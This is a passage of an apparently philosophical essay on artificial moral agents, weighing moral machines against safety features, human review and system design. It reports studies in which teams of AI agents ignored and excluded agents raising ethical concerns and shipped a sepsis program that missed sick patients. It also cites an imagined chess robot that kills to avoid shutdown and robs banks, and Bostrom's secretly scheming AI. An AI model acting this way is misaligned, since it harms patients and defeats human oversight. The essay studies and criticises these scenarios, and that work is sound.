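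The conditional is weak because the word "people" covers the officials who license a driverless taxi, the company that sells the rides and the cyclist who meets one at a junction, and the cyclist had little say. An engineer who joins the company next year can't undo the licence either. For her the condition already holds, though she may still be able to lower the car's speed, keep it out of certain streets or add remote operators. Conditional inevitability therefore means that "build moral machines" doesn't follow directly from "automation is coming", but it doesn't mean that anybody will show restraint.

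### Safe machines instead of moral ones

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think the way to prevent harm is older than computing. Engineers add safety features, such as blade guards on lawn mowers and sensors on lift doors, or people limit where they use a technology, as when they keep chainsaws out of nurseries. Scheutz claims that only morally competent robots can minimise harm, but Van Wynsberghe and Robbins don't see why robots should be the first technology to need moral reasoning as a safety feature.

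They treat unpredictability in the same way. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, may not know what move it will make next, but this worries nobody because it can only play Go.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that if the aim is to prevent harm, engineers should call the result a safe robot. In their view, the word "moral" encourages users to believe that a robot cares about them, which may help sales but deceives the public. If machine ethicists want something more than safety, they should explain what it is. Until machine ethicists give better reasons, van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on the sale of robots said to have ethical reasoning skills, but would let academic research continue.

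Formosa and Ryan call the choice between safety and moral agency a false dichotomy. Everyone wants safe machines, but they describe three kinds of case in which safety isn't enough:

- Doing nothing would allow harm, as when somebody needs rescuing.
- One person's safety competes with another's.
- Safety competes with a different value, such as a patient's right to refuse treatment.

For all three, they add the condition that a moral machine may be needed only where handing the judgement to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or "for some other reason unnecessary or inappropriate".

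This condition is close to the missing premise, and the argument depends mostly on it, but it is too loose. The word "unnecessary" would allow a moral machine wherever a person isn't strictly needed, even if a person would do the job better. The condition also covers only one alternative to a moral machine, human judgement, and omits limits on use, delays and safe stops.

The first example is rescue, since a robot designed only to avoid causing harm won't pull a drowning person out of a river. Sison and Redín reply that somebody could design a separate rescue robot. That works when designers can describe the emergency in advance, as with a pool alarm that sounds when a swimmer stops moving. It works less well when a robot delivering a patient's insulin comes across a man lying on the pavement, because the robot would have to interrupt its delivery. Even so, it could call the emergency number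 and wait a minute for instructions.

Cases where people have competing claims to safety are harder. Formosa and Ryan give two examples, a robotic triage nurse without enough medicine for everyone and a car that must hit either several people or one. Sison and Redín answer that such situations arise only if humans let them, since nobody has to exclude humans from the decision. This is convincing for triage, because a robot can propose an order of treatment for a nurse on the ward to approve. For the car, it amounts to saying that the car shouldn't be on the road. Ben Byford, a machine ethicist writing in Poulsen and colleagues, doubts that a passenger could take over, since passengers are unlikely to stay alert for a whole ride. He thinks it may be safer never to hand them control at short notice.

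However, a car that has no time to consult anyone during a crash may still follow a decision that people made years earlier. Rosas, writing in the same collection, thinks that the law should constrain how cars handle such dilemmas, and that the cars should most likely follow it as implicit ethical agents, reasoning only about the facts. This description seems to fit Formosa and Ryan's example of a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because that maximises happiness. They class this car as a very simple moral agent, but an engineer could program a car to choose the lane with the lower count without mentioning happiness, and it would crash in exactly the same way. Somebody has to make a moral choice here, but the example doesn't show that it has to be the car.

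Better engineering would also make such choices rarer. The computer ethicist Keith Miller and his colleagues raised this objection to Winfield's experiment, in which a guard robot tried to keep others from falling into a hole and couldn't save them all. They said the robot needed more capability, not more ethics. Formosa and Ryan reply that no amount of capability will remove every such case. That is true, but the case for building moral agents also depends partly on cost. A carmaker with a fixed budget might save more lives by improving a car's camera than by improving how the car decides whom to hit.

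Whenever Annie refuses her tablets, her safety conflicts with her right to refuse. Formosa and Ryan say that a robot designed only for safety might try to make sure she always takes them, which would ignore that right. But her service's alarm rules already respect it by leaving dangerous refusals to a nurse. Whether this is good enough depends on how many other calls the nurse has and how quickly she can respond.

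### What containment costs

Formosa and Ryan have a stronger case when they object to the burdens of containment. In later work, Robbins recommended "envelopment", which means giving an AI system known inputs, outputs and boundaries. A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a box, so it can't hit anyone with a plate, as a humanoid dishwashing robot might. Enveloping a self-driving car would mean building special zones with signs that the car can read in any weather, and keeping pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers out.

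This would confine the cars to a few places and leave people elsewhere exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Even inside the zone, one car might break down in front of another, or a deer might get through the fence.

This is the right sort of argument, because it compares the drawbacks of two remedies. But it compares automated cars with human drivers, and the missing premise requires a comparison between cars that weigh moral considerations and cars that don't. A car that brakes early, keeps its distance and removes the risk of drunk driving would save most of the same lives without moral sensitivity. The lives saved are therefore a reason to automate driving, but the case for giving cars moral sensitivity rests on the much smaller number of crashes in which it would change the outcome.

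Winfield, in Poulsen and colleagues, called the proposed moratorium premature in 2019 because nobody had begun to develop explicit ethical agents for sale. A company could also avoid it by not claiming that its machines are ethical agents. For example, a carmaker that decides how much room its cars give cyclists, at the expense of a smoother ride for passengers, is distributing risk among people, but the company may describe the setting in the manual as a comfort feature or not mention it at all. A rule based on what machines do would be harder to evade than one based on how companies describe them.

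### A million doses

Human review is the most flexible rival, so it is worth working out when it stops being affordable. Suppose that Annie's service has a little over 900 clients, each with a robot and three doses a day. The robots then make about 1,000,000 decisions a year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

In 100 of these decisions, something comes up that nobody foresaw when writing the alarm rules. One client refuses her tablet because she has vowed to fast until her grandson is out of surgery. Another asks the robot to keep quiet about her missing painkillers, because the son who took them is in the room.

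In this example, the robots flag 80 of the 100 cases for a person to review, though real machines may detect such cases more or less reliably. They also mistakenly flag 1 percent of the other 999,900 decisions, or 9,999, so reviewers receive 10,079 flags a year. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 840 hours, or roughly half of one full-time job.

Averaged over all the decisions, this takes three seconds of a person's time per dose, which few people would call too much. But twenty problems never reach a reviewer, and only one flag in 126 is genuine. A reviewer therefore works for ten and a half hours, on average, between real problems, and by then she may be approving everything out of habit.

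Now suppose that the service grows to ten times the size and keeps the same 840 hours of review.

| | Original service | Ten times the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Unforeseen moral problems | 100 | 1,000 |
| Problems flagged | 80 | 800 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 99,990 |
| Hours needed at five minutes a flag | 840 | 8,399 |
| Flags reviewed in 840 hours | 10,079 | 10,079 |
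| Problems a person reviews | 80 | About 80 |
| Problems nobody reviews | 20 | About 920 |

If the reviewers take flags in no particular order, they now see about 80 of the 1,000 problems, and the share of problems that nobody reviews has risen from 20 percent to 92 percent. The reviewers could look at every flag for thirty seconds, but that is hardly long enough to call a client and ask what is wrong.

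The argument from increasing automation is stronger here, but the problem comes from keeping the number of staff fixed, which growth alone doesn't require. Ten times as many clients should bring in about ten times as much money, and if the service hires in proportion, review still takes three seconds of staff time per dose. Better detection would also help. If the robots flagged one ordinary decision in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, even the larger service would have only 10,799 flags, or 900 hours of work.

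An advocate of artificial moral agents therefore has to explain why an organization can't hire more staff. In care, the obvious explanation is the shortage of carers, which Poulsen and colleagues cite repeatedly. A bank that has cut its complaints department to save money has a weaker justification.

Speed is a harder problem than volume. Byford mentions both, and gives stock-market algorithms and drones as further examples of machines that may act too fast for people. A heart tablet can usually wait half an hour for a nurse, but a car about to hit someone can't wait at all, and hiring more reviewers wouldn't help. The case for moral machines is therefore strongest where decisions are fast, the machine can't stop safely and designers can't list the situations beforehand.

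A machine that replaced the reviewers would also have to leave wrongly flagged decisions unchanged. At the larger volume, there are 99,990 of these. If the machine wrongly changed just 1 percent of them, it would make about 1,000 new mistakes, more than the 800 problems it could have solved. Human reviewers can make the same kind of mistake, so a comparison should count such mistakes for both.

### Precaution against moral machines

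Moral machines may do serious harm themselves, so the precautionary claim applies to them as well.

One danger of artificial moral agents is that people could misuse them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, found that a robot built to help a person needs very little alteration to compete with her or work against her. To help people, a robot has to predict what they will do and know what is good and bad for them, and it can use the same knowledge to hurt them. A dishonest manufacturer, a careless owner or an intruder might make the alteration. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that ordinary robots are vulnerable too, but argue that a robot whose behaviour depends on a few ethical rules gives an attacker a convenient target. They doubt that it is wise to put ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars, even under strong governance.

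Winfield builds ethical robots himself, so hostility towards the field can't explain his doubts. But the demonstration used one laboratory design, and it doesn't show how easily someone could corrupt a machine that learned its values from large amounts of text. The point about knowledge also applies to machines that aren't designed to be ethical. A car that recognises pedestrians to avoid them could use the same information to aim at them. A moral machine adds a more detailed understanding of what people want and fear.

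A second danger is that robots can all make the same mistake. Nurses make different mistakes, and a colleague may notice them. If every robot in the larger service gives too little weight to refusals, that mistake will affect about 9,000 people in one morning.

A third worry is moral deskilling, in which people who leave moral judgements to machines may get worse at making them. Formosa and Ryan reply that this is a concern only if moral machines become widespread. But the argument from increasing automation is about machines that are spreading, so this reply does little to defend it. They also say that people would still exercise their moral skills with friends and family, in novels and even in video games. Sison and Redín doubt that these are equivalent forms of practice. Deskilling could seriously weaken the rival protections, because a nurse who hasn't dealt with a refusal for a year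 will be worse at reviewing one when it reaches her.

Another worry is that moral machines might have rights or suffer. Formosa and Ryan answer that this worry applies to conscious machines, and that the machines they recommend don't need to be conscious. Their answer seems adequate for a reminder robot, provided its makers can tell whether it is conscious.

Sison and Redín find it odd that advocates of artificial moral agents cite the complexity of modern machines as a reason to build moral ones, yet treat the complexity that moral machines would add as a detail to work out later.

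There is also a precautionary argument for building moral machines. Formosa and Ryan suggest that if AI systems ever match people's general intelligence, it may be prudent to have already learned how to give machines internal ethical constraints. Since precaution can support either side, choosing between them requires estimating how likely and how bad each harm is, but the appeal to precaution was supposed to make those estimates unnecessary.

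Builders can reduce the risks by limiting the machine's moral decisions. Poulsen lets built-in safety features override these decisions, and allows the machine to make them only in situations set in advance. He thinks building a surgical robot as an explicit moral agent would rarely be sensible, because a moral decision that interrupted the operation could injure the patient. These limits make a moral machine safer by combining it with the alternatives to moral agency. But they also restrict it to foreseen situations, even though the main reason for building it was to handle unforeseen ones.

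### Evidence for the missing premise

The missing premise is comparative, so evidence for it has to compare different ways of protecting people. Poulsen's study of a value-sensitive care robot doesn't make that comparison, because people may like the robot and still be better off with an extra nurse.

A care service could start cheaply by recording, for each unforeseen moral problem that comes to light, how long it took for the harm to become irreversible and whether the robot could have stopped safely in the meantime. If 95 out of 100 problems allowed an hour for review, the case for a moral machine would rest on the other five. Designers could then check how many of those five a simple new rule would have covered.

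The next step would be a trial in which the service could divide its clients at random into two groups and spend the same amount on protecting each. One group would get more reviewers and better alarm rules. The other would keep the existing alarms and get robots that weigh moral considerations. A panel that included clients would judge the outcomes without knowing which group they came from. It would have to examine ordinary decisions as well as difficult ones, to catch any that the robots or the reviewers had made worse. Such a trial would be easier to set up now than in 2018, because language models can discuss a refused tablet in plain English.

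The researchers should then repeat the trial at ten times the volume on the same budgets, because high volume strains review. They should also pay outsiders to try to corrupt both arrangements. If the moral robots did clearly better for the same money, or equally well for much less, and withstood attack about as well, the premise would hold for reminding people to take medicine but would still be unproven for trains.

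Testing cars on the road would take too long because crashes that force a choice between people are rare. Researchers could instead replay recorded near misses in a simulator, comparing a car that weighs moral considerations with an equally expensive car that follows fixed rules and has better brakes. If the second car hurt fewer people, carmakers should spend the money on better brakes rather than on moral reasoning.

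## Does a good system need parts that respond to moral value?

Better brakes make a car safer, although brakes don't respond to moral value. People sometimes assume that a system that treats people well must have parts that do so too, which is the fallacy of division. They also commit the fallacy of composition when they assume that putting well-behaved parts together will produce a well-behaved system. Both mistakes are easy to make when thinking about machines.

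### Ten good robots and a simple switch

Suppose a care home has ten residents, each with a robot that can distinguish urgent calls from trivial ones. One night during a heatwave, all ten residents call within half an hour, and each robot correctly classifies its resident's call as urgent. The night nurse can answer only four calls in that time. She takes them in the order they arrive, so she does not reach the seventh caller, a man with chest pain, within the half-hour.

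No robot made a mistake, yet six people who needed help didn't get it, and one of them may be dying. Better judgement in any single robot wouldn't have helped, because it had no information about the other nine rooms. A really good robot would find out about the other residents before it called, as an advocate of moral machines could argue, but only if somebody had connected the robots. It could give up its place only if somebody had decided that robots may rank residents. Both are features of the system, and even with a perfect ranking, six calls would go unanswered.

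Testing the robots one at a time would never reveal the problem, and it would rarely appear on ordinary nights. If each resident independently had a one in twenty chance of making an urgent call in any half-hour, five or more would call in the same half-hour about once in two years of ten-hour nights. If a heatwave raised that chance to one in two, five or more would call in over six out of ten half-hours.

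The same home has a hoist that lifts residents out of bed. Its four straps clip into buckles, each with a switch inside, and a safety interlock powers the motor only when all four switches are closed. This prevents falls very reliably, but the switches don't detect whether the load is a person. A hoist that weighed the risk of a fall against a resident's hurry to reach the toilet would be more morally sensitive but probably less safe.

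The people who designed the hoist were thinking about broken hips, and so are the carers who use it. The example therefore shows only that some parts of a good system need not respond to moral value, not that the system can do without anyone who does. Whether any of the responsive parts has to be a machine depends on what the system is likely to encounter.

### When the rules run out

The best reason to have responsive parts at the point where the system acts is that rules don't cover every situation. Suppose that smoke is filling the corridor and the hoist's motor won't start because one of its buckles is broken. Nobody who designed the interlock wanted a broken buckle to keep a resident in a burning building. Unlike the switch, a carer can see that the rule now defeats its own purpose, hold the loose strap and press the override.

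If the designers added a rule for fires, they would also need one for floods, and another for a resident whose arm is in plaster. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, the philosopher Joris Graff (2024) argues that no such list would be complete. He draws on John McDowell, Martha Nussbaum and other philosophers influenced by Aristotle, who think that good people rely on what Graff calls moral sensitivity, the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally, and how. This skill is a little like perception, since people often see what they ought to do without working it out.

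Rules can help someone who has this skill, but they can't replace it. A rule has to refer to features that can recur, and much of what matters between people can't recur. For example, what someone owes an old friend depends partly on a history that no other two people share.

Graff applies this to a robot whose patient refuses his medicine. Whether it should alert the family depends on how clearly the patient is thinking and on whether his relatives are overbearing. A programmer who wrote a rule that the robot should alert relatives who are "appropriately concerned" would need further rules for recognising appropriate concern, which may show in a tone of voice or in how often a daughter visits.

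If this is right, a system that will face unforeseen situations needs some part that can detect when a rule no longer serves its purpose. That part can be a person wherever one can act in time and without too great a burden. Elsewhere it would have to be a machine, but Graff doubts that machines can have this skill.

### Can a machine have moral sensitivity?

A machine that follows rules of the form "if these features are present, do this" can respond only to the kinds of features on its list. Graff thinks that robots like the Andersons', which learn a principle from examples, have the same limitation, because people still choose the duties and rate the examples. Neural networks are more promising, since they can pick out features from raw data themselves.

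His objection to neural networks comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that any finite set of examples is compatible with many ways of continuing. A pupil who has seen 2, 4, 6, 8 might continue in a bizarre way and insist that he was doing the same thing. People mostly continue as their teachers expect because they share a biology and an upbringing, part of what Wittgenstein called a form of life. A network shares neither, and it sometimes generalises strangely. Researchers have caused a network to label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon by making changes too small to matter to a human viewer.

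When a machine learns to respond to the wrong feature in a moral task, the mistake could be hard to spot. Graff imagines a robot that appears to have learned to stop a forgetful patient from eating gluten. It may instead have learned to stop him from eating anything that looks like bread, and nobody would know until a shop began to sell gluten-free loaves.

Graff argues that we couldn't reliably predict that such a machine would behave as well as a good person, though he doesn't say it never could. He thinks more examples wouldn't solve this, because moral situations are hard to turn into training data and new ones keep arising in society. People make moral mistakes too, but we can explain to a person what she did wrong and see whether she has understood, whereas he says we can only retrain a network.

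Language models have weakened this last argument. A model asked to imagine how the patient felt about his loaf will probably produce a thoughtful paragraph and an apology, but a model trained on human writing might do so whether or not its behaviour was about to improve. A person's apology is evidence about their future behaviour because we know roughly what tends to follow it. For a language model, somebody has to test what follows, perhaps by offering the patient a rye loaf, a gluten-free roll and a bowl of couscous (which contains gluten) and watching what the robot does.

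Graff's doubts are most serious for a machine that works alone. If the patient can ring a nurse when the robot takes away his bread, the nurse can correct the mistake within ten minutes and report it.

He does accept artificial moral agents in some limited areas, especially where public bodies ought to be impersonal and officials shouldn't use discretion. His example is triage after a disaster, for which most countries already use checklists or decision trees. He contrasts this with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly because its staff relied on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to look at individual cases.

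This is awkward for the advocate. Graff is most willing to use these machines where rules are nearly sufficient, but those areas have little need for a machine that can cope when rules aren't enough. He allows exceptions, such as self-driving cars, which might save enough lives to be worth having despite some wrong moral decisions.

### Decisions that belong to somebody

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) argues that engineers could at best produce "a shallow simulacrum of ethics". His objection would apply even to a machine that always chose correctly. He imagines Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam can't decide, so he installs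 an app that accurately predicts the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well.

Most readers will feel that something has gone wrong. Yet nobody minds when Brian, in another of Sparrow's examples, uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow explains the difference by saying that moral problems are personal in a way that mathematical ones aren't. Brian can take the correct answer from anyone, but Adam's decision remains his own whatever advice he takes, and any remorse he feels will be about what he did.

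Sparrow thinks that moral advice also gets much of its weight from the person giving it. The same sentence can be profound when it comes from a woman who has faced the same choice, and banal when it is printed on a tea towel. In his view, machines have no lives that could give their words this weight, and no faces or bodies to help us tell a wise machine from a foolish one. They also cannot feel remorse, so no decision is really a decision for them.

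All this could be true without undermining functional morality. Sparrow grants that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and can convey more or less respect for people. If a robot takes account of Annie's wish for privacy, she benefits whether or not the robot could be sorry for ignoring it. Adam's behaviour seems shallow partly because he was there and could have made the decision himself. His case doesn't show what a robot should do when it can't reach anyone at night.

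Sparrow claims that moral advisers, unlike engineers, can't be more or less reliable. This claim is harder to accept. A hospital choosing between two clinical ethicists would be foolish to ignore that families regularly regretted following the advice of one of them. A good record is some evidence of wisdom, though not the same thing, and a machine could have such a record.

Sparrow's argument does give a reason for keeping people in the system that is unrelated to error rates. Suppose a program stopped Zack's treatment and no doctor, relative or manager regarded this as something they had done. Even if the choice was right, Adam would have nobody to ask about it and nobody who could be sorry. Sparrow concludes that the designers or users are responsible for such choices anyway, and that this may be a strong reason not to use the machine if the stakes are high enough.

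### A robot faced with a hole

Sparrow and Graff discuss imaginary machines. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a real one that tries to stop others from falling into a hole. Before each move, the robot simulates its options and estimates how dangerous each would be, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. The paper illustrates this with a person who is walking towards the hole:

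| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, risking some damage to itself to knock her off course.

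In the experiment, small wheeled robots took the place of people, and the hole was a virtual square 60 centimetres wide. Only the rescuer, called A, could detect the hole. A laptop simulated about 30 possible moves for A every half-second, looking ten seconds ahead. To rescue another robot, A drove towards it and triggered its collision avoidance, which made it turn away.

On its own, A always avoided the hole. When one other robot was in danger, A always saved it. Winfield and colleagues don't state how many runs they did in either trial. They did 33 runs with two robots heading for the hole. A saved at least one robot in about 58 percent of them, or 19 runs, and both in 9 percent, or 3 runs. It saved neither in the other 14. In one of those failures, A tried to reach both robots at once and ran out of time.

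Even the successes were largely due to luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so A sometimes detected danger to one of them slightly earlier and went toward that one. A rule for breaking ties would probably have helped, but Winfield and colleagues left it out because they thought it needed an ethical rather than an engineering justification.

The experiment tests one part of a system. A fence around the hole would have saved both robots in all 33 runs and, like the interlock on the hoist, would have needed no simulation. A second rescuer might not have helped much, since both rescuers could have tried to save the same robot unless somebody had given them a way to divide the work.

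Keith Miller, Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky object to describing what A does as ethical decision-making. Computers choose between options all the time, but the three argue that a decision is ethical because it belongs to a process in which the agent develops ethical expertise. A learned nothing from one run to the next, so they conclude that publicity suggesting it made ethical decisions was misleading.

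Winfield's own claims were fairly modest. In his blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) writes that he and his colleagues set out to test their simulation software and "ended up building a minimally ethical robot". He told the electronics magazine Elektor that a robot can be ethical because somebody programmed it to be, but that his were hard-wired and couldn't choose whether to behave well. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* includes an even narrower suggestion, that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, namely consequences.

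Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky's criterion seems too strict. A man who gives up the last seat in a lifeboat won't develop any further expertise, but he has surely made an ethical decision. But Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky are right about the publicity, because most people who hear that a robot faced an ethical dilemma will imagine it deliberating. A is a borderline case of responding to moral value, because danger to others changes what it does, but only through one fixed rule.

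### Language models questioned alone

Language models can at least discuss moral dilemmas, and researchers have tested them on many of the textbook ones. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven of the eight models would pull the lever in the standard trolley problem, while one declined to choose. When pressed to decide, all eight judged that Heinz, a man in a well-known psychological test, was justified in stealing a drug he couldn't afford to save his dying wife. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Six models chose betrayal at once, a seventh switched to it after first choosing to cooperate, and one declined to choose.

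This tests only the individual parts of a system, and only what they say, not what they do. Answers to famous dilemmas are also poor evidence of moral sensitivity, because the models were almost certainly trained on many discussions of those dilemmas. A model might analyze the Heinz dilemma perfectly and still fail to recognize what matters when a patient hides her tablets.

Developers also publish documents on how they want their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned both into scoring guides. The guide adapted from Claude's constitution has eight headings, including equality, protection from cruelty, personal freedoms and socioeconomic rights. The guide based on the Model Spec has six, including lawful conduct,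 privacy and respect for creators' rights.

According to Shen and colleagues, Anthropic trains Claude to follow its constitution, but it isn't known whether OpenAI trains its models on the Model Spec. Many of the Model Spec's principles are written as instructions to a whole system, and a developer could supply these instructions when the model runs. So even a document about a model's values may also describe the rest of the system.

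### The same model alone and in a team

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) points out that most studies of fairness test one language model at a time, although developers increasingly combine several. A few recent studies have compared how the same model behaves alone and with other models, which directly tests whether good parts make a good system.

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to harm someone for the greater good. Each model rated the dilemmas alone, and then two or three copies of it discussed them for six rounds and tried to agree. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 36 percent higher in groups than alone (a coefficient of 0.31, with a standard error of 0.046). For dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing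 a man to his death to save five others, the odds rose by about 81 percent. Ratings of less direct harm didn't change significantly.

Human groups shift in the same direction, and being more willing to sacrifice one person for five isn't obviously an error. But copies of one model reached different verdicts than they did alone merely because they had talked to one another, so a hospital that had approved the model's judgement in solo tests wouldn't know what a panel of three copies would recommend. The study tests only the stated opinions of a very small system.

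Shen and colleagues gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model, then examined the finished work. Ten tasks were to write a consulting proposal, for instance on how to make a regional bank more profitable, and came from cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. The other two were to build software, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In every task, business goals conflicted with ethical ones.

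When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1, single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than teams' proposals on a seven-point scale. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. A language model assigned these scores, but human raters who assessed 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical, though by a smaller margin.

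Transcripts suggest what went wrong. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics. Agents with a broader view raised concerns by email, but the others ignored the emails and then stopped including those agents. The teams also scored higher on business goals, so they didn't do worse at everything.

Better component models sometimes narrowed the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.48 to 0.05 for consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 for sepsis. For news recommendations, it stayed at 0.14 because single agents and teams improved by the same amount. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

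Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tried to close the gap by changing the team. They ran five Claude models, each as a single agent and as a team of one project manager and eight coders, usually about 30 times per arrangement. The sepsis task had two goals, to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445, so no program could meet both goals.

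Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases as a team than alone. The drop was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. But on the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, 3 points, while the others dropped by 12 to 17. A team that behaves well on one task may therefore behave badly on another.

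The coders in a team mostly kept to their own modules. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program and find that it was missing sick patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they found it. After Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the single agents' average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. This is a correlation, and the language model that identified the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced what it identified.

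In the best remedy, the project manager wrote a safety document for the whole team, and one coder was responsible for making the whole program safe and had the authority to change anyone's code. Making every coder responsible for fixing any safety problem it saw, wherever it came from, did not reliably help, and neither did having the coders review one another's work.

The agents in each comparison ran on the same model, so these results are strong evidence that good parts don't guarantee a good system. They don't show that a system can be good without responsive parts, because the coder in charge of safety was a copy of a model that had done fairly well alone. Srinivasan and colleagues also didn't test anything like the hoist's interlock, such as an automatic check that rejects any program that misses more than 5 percent of the sepsis cases in the training records.

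### Varying the parts and the system separately

Srinivasan and colleagues came closest to varying both the parts and the system, since they ran five models alone and in several kinds of team. But the models differ in many ways besides how they respond to moral value. Anthropic had also trained all five to behave well, so the results don't show how well a good arrangement would work with parts that don't respond to moral value at all.

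A cleaner experiment could use a simulated care home with ten residents, where real nurses take turns playing the night nurse at a screen. Two kinds of robot would use the same language model to describe what was happening in a resident's room, so neither would have better information. One kind would look up the action for each description in a table that experienced carers had written beforehand. In the other, the model would choose the action.

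Before starting, the researchers would have to check that the robots differed in the intended way. They could change one morally important fact that the table didn't mention, such as the reason a resident gave for refusing help. The robots with the table should behave as before, and the others should change their behavior for the better.

Each kind of robot would then work in two arrangements. In the basic one, calls would reach the nurse in order of arrival. In the other, all calls would go on one list with the most dangerous first, and the nurse could summon a colleague from the next building and would have the authority to overrule any robot. All four combinations of robot and arrangement would face the same simulated nights. On half of these nights, the table would cover everything that happened. On the other half, the residents would have problems that a separate team had invented and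 kept secret from the table's authors. A panel that didn't know which combination it was judging would count serious harms, including refusals that somebody wrongly overrode.

The nights with secret problems would be the most informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on those nights the robots that choose for themselves reduced serious harms per hundred nights from 40 to 30 in the basic arrangement, but only from 15 to 14 in the better one. Those robots would then be mostly a substitute for good organisation, and a well-run home would gain little by buying them. Suppose instead that they made no difference in the basic arrangement, because nobody could act on what they noticed, but reduced harms from 15 to 5 in the better one. The home would then need both the robots and the better arrangement, and it should reorganise its night shift before buying the robots.

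## Does confusing the two designs leave concern about machines unfocused?

A care home can reorganise its night shift only if somebody notices that the night shift was the problem. Suppose a local newspaper covers the heatwave night, when ten robots correctly flagged ten urgent calls and the only nurse answered four, under the headline "Autonomous robots leave man with chest pain waiting". Readers write to the council about dangerous robots, and the council replies that it shares their concern. Because nobody has identified staffing as the problem, the home still has one nurse at night the following summer.

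Johnson and Verdicchio, in *AI Anxiety*, and again in *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), argue that much public fear of AI goes astray in roughly this way. Their argument amounts to four steps:

1. A harm arises in a system of people, machines and rules.
2. Somebody describes the harm as something a machine did.
3. The description calls the machine "autonomous", and readers take this to mean that it has a will of its own.
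4. What such a machine does seems to be nobody's decision, so the worry doesn't attach to any decision that a person could change.

None of these steps is inevitable. A reader who knows that "autonomous" only means the robots run unattended may ask who was supposed to answer them. Even a reader who thinks the robots have wills of their own can ask who bought them. Like Johnson's earlier claim about the word "agent", this claim needs evidence about readers.

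### Three sources of misdirected fear

The first source is sociotechnical blindness, which means seeing the program but not the system around it. Johnson and Verdicchio contrast a trading program with a stock exchange, which also includes the people who installed such programs and who treat their output as a purchase or sale.

Johnson and Verdicchio find this blindness in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which describes an AI that improves itself, prepares in secret and then attacks humanity. They compare this to a global stock exchange where bots keep trading after nobody wants money any more and there are no companies behind the shares. The comparison is effective against the idea of an AI that runs for years with no people to maintain it, but less effective against the secret preparation, which would happen while people were still running the power stations.

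The second source is the confusion of machine autonomy with moral autonomy. *Reframing AI Discourse* explains how a machine can seem to have a will when it doesn't. For example, a program might buy shares in the best company according to fixed criteria, and two companies might tie for first place. One version of the program asks its owner to choose. Another picks at random, so it needs less human input and has more machine autonomy. This second version is no freer than the first. Its owner can't predict which shares she will get because she doesn't know how the program generates its random numbers.

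Johnson and Verdicchio add that hardware and software limit what a machine can do, even if its behavior within those limits is unpredictable. Nobody knows exactly where a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, will go next, but it won't climb the walls. They make the same point against the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who imagined a chess-playing robot that kills to avoid being unplugged, and that breaks into computers and robs banks to get more resources for chess. "Who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" they ask. Somebody would have had to give it an arm, sensors for finding its victim and software to control them, or at least the means of acquiring such skills.

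The third source is a mistaken picture of how technology develops, much like the one Johnson criticised in 2006. People who write about the distant future of AI often describe an endpoint and leave out the human decisions needed to reach it.

Johnson and Verdicchio accept that badly bounded AI could get out of human control, and that switching it off would be more disruptive as people came to depend on it. But they want people to worry about those who invest in AI, design it and decide when it has been tested enough. They advise readers to "follow the humans" and ask which humans' interests a new system will serve.

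### One worry and two questions

"Autonomous AI is getting out of control" is a good example of an unfocused worry. It doesn't specify a machine, or who should be controlling it, or what would count as an improvement. Somebody who holds it could ask two more useful questions:

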